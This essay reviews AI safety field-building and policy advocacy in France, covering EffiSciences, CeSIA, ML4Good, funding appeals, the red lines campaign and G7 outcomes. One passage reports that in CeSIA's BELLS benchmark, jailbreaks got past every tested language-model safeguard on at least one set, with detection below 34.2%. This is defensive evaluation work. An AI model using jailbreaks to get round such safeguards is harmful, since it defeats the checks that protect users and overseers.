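The other remedy for scarce internships was to create more. EffiSciences had one research intern by June 2023, hoped to open a programme for others, and was considering a research lab at a university in Paris. It was right about the shortage, and that diagnosis has held up. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes trained candidates who eventually take jobs in other fields because they need an income, and the audit cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. But interns need supervisors, who are also scarce, and unless the number of permanent jobs grows too, new internships mostly shift the shortage to the next stage of people's careers.

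Chris Clay's *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (2025) questions whether research is the right career for most of these people. After about 30 hours investigating, Clay had counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships but knew of only three for people who did not want to be researchers, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet most of the people Clay spoke to thought the field needed other skills more, and a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism had ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement highest. Clay argued that someone who just misses a research fellowship might be outstanding in government or advocacy but never tries because research looks like the only way into the field.

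Clay also thought employers favoured former researchers for management jobs because a research fellowship is an easy way to show commitment to the cause. Several people with experience of hiring or training disagreed with the implied remedy. One said they would choose a researcher over an experienced manager with an MBA, because they could teach the researcher to manage people but could not teach the manager enough technical material to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and said that the non-technical people they had once taught mathematics at an effective altruist organisation had all dropped out. This is a good argument about people who manage research, but a weaker one about people who speak to journalists or legislators.

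Ségerie replied that they strongly agreed with Clay, and that ML4Good had created a governance camp for this reason. Dana and colleagues had already planned training days on AI governance and wanted to reach schools of political science. ML4Good announced four European camps for summer and autumn 2026, two technical and two on governance and strategy, a track that also covers operations, media and field-building.

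While the governance curriculum was still in development, Oliveira expected about 40% of it to come from the technical curriculum, so the new camps keep some of the knowledge that the hiring managers wanted. In *Experience report*, a participant in a governance camp in Lyon says that people there learned to read papers about transformers without panicking, though not to build a transformer. The participant had expected everyone to agree that AI was dangerous and needed regulation, but found people arguing about how soon advanced AI would arrive and which interventions would help.

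## The case for funding AI safety work in France

Most of the argument for doing AI safety work in France comes from two appeals to donors on Manifund, first by EffiSciences and then by CeSIA, and from CeSIA's later announcement. France has exceptional mathematicians and computer scientists, but nobody was preparing them to work on AI safety. French policy also affects European and international rules. This team already had the university contacts to make use of both the talent and the policy influence. EffiSciences mainly emphasised the talent, while CeSIA put more weight on policy.

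### Talent without a pipeline

EffiSciences told donors that France has some of the best researchers in the world, especially in mathematics and computer science. It gave no evidence, but the claim is not very controversial. Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, says much the same in *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance*, and adds that these researchers can attract the best people from other countries. But this talent only strengthens the case for funding if some of these researchers would move into AI safety. They may prefer their own subjects, or want to work on AI safety but be unable to find a job in it.

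EffiSciences also wrote that France "didn't have any AI safety pipeline" before it began to create one, and that it was still the only organisation in the country doing this kind of field-building. This is true only on a narrow definition of AI safety. Institut Montaigne lists a national programme on trustworthy AI for critical systems among France's strengths, along with a group of industrial companies working on it. Engineers who work on trustworthy AI don't usually study whether an AI system might escape human control, so EffiSciences had found a gap. But those engineers may have been closer to the field than a student who had never heard of it.

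The gap could also mean that there was little demand. The 700 students EffiSciences reached are evidence of student interest, but not of demand from employers. Employer demand has grown since. According to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), Inria, the national computing research institute, has launched a €13.5 million research programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems. The programme will presumably need some of the people the bootcamps train.

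This premise weakened as EffiSciences succeeded. By CeSIA's 2024 appeal, the team could cite more than 1,000 students and a working pipeline, so a new organisation needed another justification.

### France's influence on the rules

In its late-2024 announcement, CeSIA noted that Meta, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, Mistral AI and OpenAI all had research centres or offices in France. It thought this made French policy particularly influential, and gave the negotiations over the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, as an example. France had expressed significant reservations about the law. France also strongly advocated open-source AI, which worried CeSIA because a model is hard to control once anyone can download it. In February 2025, France would host the AI Action Summit, the successor to the summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

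This suggests that France can influence the rules, but donors also need to know whether a small non-profit can persuade French policymakers. France has reasons to resist because it has AI companies to protect, and CeSIA told donors that policymakers might resist because of ideological differences or "bad economic incentives".

The summit was an early test, and it went badly. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* cites it as the best example of how fast political interest in safety can fade. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", and President Macron promised that France would accelerate. CeSIA was less than a year old and could hardly have prevented this. Still, a government that hosts a summit can use it to promote whatever it already wants, which in this case was investment.

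By December 2025, CeSIA was describing France as "a driving force in EU AI regulation". *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a third Manifund appeal, calls France the "ideal champion state" for international limits on AI because of this role, its upcoming G7 presidency and its permanent seat on the UN Security Council. A year earlier, CeSIA had cited France's reservations about the same European regulation as a sign of the country's importance. Both descriptions may be partly true, but overcoming a government's objections is different work from encouraging it to lead. The argument is also hard to test if reluctance and enthusiasm both count in France's favour.

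### The team and its budget

The accredited courses support EffiSciences' claim of good university partnerships. CeSIA's team also included Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, and Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of a well-known paper on how a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. The team was well qualified for teaching and research, but the new case for funding depended on policy, where it had much less experience. EffiSciences had promised to approach policy "with extreme care". CeSIA admitted that it was hard to find people with both deep knowledge of the subject and good connections in government.

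CeSIA budgeted $338,000 for its first 12 months: $212,000 for salaries, $74,000 for programmes and $52,000 for general expenses such as offices, travel and computing. It had already raised $150,000 and needed another $188,000. The salary budget covered the equivalent of six full-time staff at about $35,000 each, which is low for people with these qualifications. Of the programme money, $50,000 would go to research grants and internships and $24,000 to talks, round tables and workshops. The internship money directly addressed the shortage of places, but at the staff rate it would pay for only about 17 months of one person's work.

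Nathan Metzger wanted to contribute but could not. He thought the coming summit made France strategically valuable and that efforts there were severely underfunded. He complained in a comment on the proposal that it had a high minimum, a "short fuse" and "very low public visibility". On Manifund, a pledge goes through only if the project reaches its minimum. Metzger asked for another way to give, and Berthet replied with a link for donations to EffiSciences and promised to pass the money on to CeSIA.

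The 2018 report attributed the difficulties of small projects to funders who could not tell which ones were good. Metzger, however, had already decided that this project was good, but heard about it too late. The December 2025 appeal did no better in public, with nothing raised towards its $150,000 minimum nine days before it closed. Longview Philanthropy, which had already funded CeSIA, had recommended it for $2 million over two years, although none of that money had arrived yet. This fits the 2018 report's description of a field in which funding depends on existing relationships.

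### What the team thought could go wrong

EffiSciences warned that AI safety, or EffiSciences itself, might get a bad reputation in France and put talented people off. It hoped to prevent this by talking to people on different sides of the debate. CeSIA saw the first signs in France of a conflict between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals mostly with harms such as discrimination, and feared that a failed project might polarise the public discussion. It therefore invited experts from different fields to the same round tables. Later participants included Mistral AI, Mozilla and the French data protection and cybersecurity agencies.

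A 2026 OpinionWay poll for CeSIA is mildly encouraging about public opinion. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reports that 62% of respondents wanted AI directed above all towards "safety, rights and ethics", against 21% for performance and innovation, and that 75% feared losing control of some AI systems. But one answer combined safety with ethics, so the poll can't show how people would choose between them. The quarrel CeSIA feared was, in any case, mainly among experts.

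EffiSciences also warned that the people it trained might not find internships or jobs. This was still a problem in mid-2026, when Ségerie wrote that applications to AI safety programmes had multiplied many times over, while the field had few places to do the work and no training route into lobbying. Ségerie also wrote that about 150 of 400 ML4Good alumni were working at places such as the EU AI Office. That share is lower than the one in the EA Forum comment on ML4Good's results, perhaps because the two counts use different definitions.

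### Nanda's question and Berthet's reply

Neel Nanda asked why such a small, new organisation was taking on advocacy, research and field-building at once, and how worried it was about being "spread too thin". He also admired Variengien's paper and suggested adding it to the team description, where it now appears.

Berthet agreed that CeSIA might eventually have to narrow its work, but thought it was worth trying several approaches first to see which had the most impact. All three activities seemed important "to nudge France towards more safety", and they supported one another. CeSIA also had more than 15 dedicated volunteers, who gave it capacity beyond that of its staff.

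Berthet then discussed each activity. The team had done field-building for two years, knew how much time it took, and recruited volunteers through it. The research was mainly BELLS, a benchmark for the safeguards that monitor language models. It needed only a few people, could shrink if money ran short, and put CeSIA in touch with public institutions interested in its tools. Advocacy was the least developed. CeSIA had discussed technical collaboration with a few public institutions but had "yet to engage on advocacy per se", and was still recruiting for the policy role. For public awareness, it had one person working about half-time and three or four volunteers, who were trying outreach through journalists, a newsletter and social media. Berthet expected to learn more within weeks about what worked, and said CeSIA could scale back some of this outreach.

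This is a sensible answer for an organisation a few months old, but its parts conflict somewhat. If field-building supplies the volunteers and research helps CeSIA gain access to policymakers, CeSIA can't drop either without weakening the rest. Volunteers also take time to manage. Berthet didn't say what result would lead CeSIA to drop an activity. A few weeks might be long enough to find out whether people read a newsletter, but not whether an official has changed their mind.

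### How CeSIA narrowed its work

CeSIA had broadened by late 2024, with eight employees, three freelancers and four main activities, after it split advocacy into AI governance and public outreach. It repeated that it might narrow its focus later.

Some evidence suggests that the activities did help one another. In the BELLS tests, every safeguard performed badly on at least one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), with detection rates below 34.2%. The OECD added BELLS to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and CeSIA could use the results when it explained AI risks to officials. However, CeSIA also said the rationale for its research was "creating new narratives" for such discussions. This aim is awkward because a finding that safeguards worked well would have been less useful for that purpose.

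CeSIA then moved ML4Good, its best-known programme, into a separate organisation with its own executive director, Nia Gardner, and a plan for ten camps a year. CeSIA kept its university course and its textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. Berthet had talked about dropping activities that turned out to matter less. Here CeSIA instead separated a successful one, which is probably a better solution because it frees CeSIA's time without ending the work.

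The three jobs CeSIA advertised in spring 2026 were in communications, policy analysis and operations. CeSIA said applicants did not need French and could work remotely from elsewhere in the EU or the UK. This hiring makes sense for CeSIA's current work, but it differs greatly from the original case for training French researchers.

Much of that work concerns "red lines", AI uses or capabilities that governments would agree to prohibit. In September 2025 CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 people signed it, including 12 Nobel laureates. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for an international agreement, and by early December nothing suggested that governments would meet it.

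In the December 2025 appeal, CeSIA proposed two ways to turn the call into policy. It would try to get AI companies to agree on common risk thresholds, because their own differ. CeSIA said OpenAI's threshold for AI speeding up AI research was a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's was twofold. It would also look for a government to champion red lines, and aim for a G7 statement in June 2026 and a UN General Assembly resolution in September. The G7 statement would commit members to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case AI crossed a red line or there was an extreme warning.

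CeSIA listed seven levels of success, from documenting what it had learned to a UN resolution opening negotiations. Almost any project would reach the lowest level. The appeal also names Berthet as chief operating officer, so Berthet still held that post in December 2025.

CeSIA does fewer kinds of work than it did in 2024, but a team of seven now tries to influence the French government, the European Union, the G7 and the UN, which partly answers Nanda's concern.

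### Activity and changed policy

The French presidency of the G7 was the clearest test of the later strategy. The French government's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026) lists safe AI as one of four priorities. It calls on members to recognise that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical and biological weapons, and describes naming these risks as a precondition for dealing with them together. That part closely matches CeSIA's own position. But when ministers met in Paris on 29 May, they made the clearest progress on protecting children online, as CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported. According to Ségerie, their declaration covered cyber risks and weapons but left out loss of control.

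Ségerie considers the wording on weapons and cyber risks a positive development but doesn't claim credit for CeSIA. Another plausible cause is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Ségerie accepts that this may have raised political awareness of cyber risks more than every civil society organisation combined.

Other French positions went against CeSIA's advice. The government wanted the G7 to promote open-source AI and referred to the "supposed" security risks of open-source AI. France also supported the Digital Omnibus, a European measure that would delay the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by nearly two years, as CeSIA complained.

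CeSIA's contribution to the G7 also came late. With the Paris Peace Forum, it consulted researchers and funders in ten countries about research on AI and cybersecurity. Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* gave funders until 19 May to respond, ten days before the ministers met. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) published the resulting white paper, *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber Capable AI*, in July. The white paper came too late to influence the declaration, though it may have influenced later discussions.

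CeSIA mostly reports activity of this kind. The final report of the Paris summit's expert consultation cited CeSIA 11 times, which shows that its submission was read. Ségerie has spoken at the French Senate twice and led a workshop on red lines at the 2026 Delhi summit with officials from the EU, Japan, Brazil and elsewhere. But the Delhi summit's declaration contained only voluntary commitments, as CeSIA pointed out in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*.

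The largest audience figure comes from YouTube, where CeSIA advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers. One of the videos got more than three million views in a month, which CeSIA calculated was almost 10% of the French people who use YouTube. The calculation counts every view as a different person in France, although some people watch twice and many French speakers live elsewhere. Nobody seems to have checked what viewers believed afterwards.

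The best evidence of changed policy is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with parts of the AI Act. According to Ségerie, CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting and its recommendations appear word for word in the final draft. If so, CeSIA affected the text of an official document, which is stronger evidence of influence than a meeting or a citation. Ségerie doesn't identify the recommendations, though, and other contributors may have asked for the same things. Comparing CeSIA's submissions with the successive drafts would settle much of this.

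French interest in AI safety has at least revived. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that Macron invited researchers, practitioners and industry figures to a meeting on the subject at the Élysée on 9 November. This renewed interest would be hard to attribute to any one organisation, because AI had been in the news so often over the previous year.

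### Ségerie's argument for political will

Ségerie defended the newer strategy in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), arguing that the field already knows enough to act. This nearly reverses the reasoning of the 2018 report, in which excellent research would bring credibility and credibility would make policymakers listen. Berthet has not publicly endorsed Ségerie's argument.

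The argument starts with AI companies' failure to follow existing best practices. SaferAI, a French organisation that rates their risk management, gave Anthropic the highest score, 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would score 59%. Ségerie thinks competition prevents companies from adopting these practices voluntarily, so governments have to require them. Governments won't do so because most of the 100 to 1,000 people with the most influence over AI policy don't yet believe in the problem, and many have never had a serious conversation about it. Ségerie guesses that perhaps five people in France are meeting policymakers and journalists to change this.

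The SaferAI figures support only part of the conclusion. Enforcing the best current practices would be a large improvement, but even at 59%, no company's practices cover the remaining 41 points, and some of those may well need more research. Ségerie grants that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that research should continue. The claim is about where extra people and money would help most, and the small number of advocates is a good argument for it.

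It is less clear that governments hold back from regulating AI because they doubt the risk. Some people fear that early regulation will lock in bad rules, and Ségerie answers that a high risk of catastrophe makes waiting worse. But someone who accepts the risk may still think that a particular law would do more harm than good, or that their country would lose too much by slowing down alone. France, for example, named cyber and weapons risks at the G7 while it supported a delay to the AI Act.

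Ségerie also describes a drawback of working inside institutions that the earlier appeals did not mention. CeSIA removed the page about AI risks from its website to look more institutional, which Ségerie now considers a mistake. On another occasion, about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed the red lines call, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no specific risks. CeSIA declined to sign it and sent its own, which did name them. An organisation that hides its main concern to get a meeting may have nothing distinctive to say there.

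Persuasion is also slow. Ségerie cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that a single meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves "almost nothing". He argues that policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people, so funders should stop rejecting groups because another one already covers the subject. His argument is plausible, but it suggests that five people in France are far too few for the strategy to work soon.

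Ségerie wants funders to judge advocacy by the number of minds it changes, but admits that its effects are mostly "illegible". American advocates partly solve this by counting the members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, a total that had reached 40 by mid-2026. A similar count of French legislators and ministers would show whether anyone had persuaded them, though not who.
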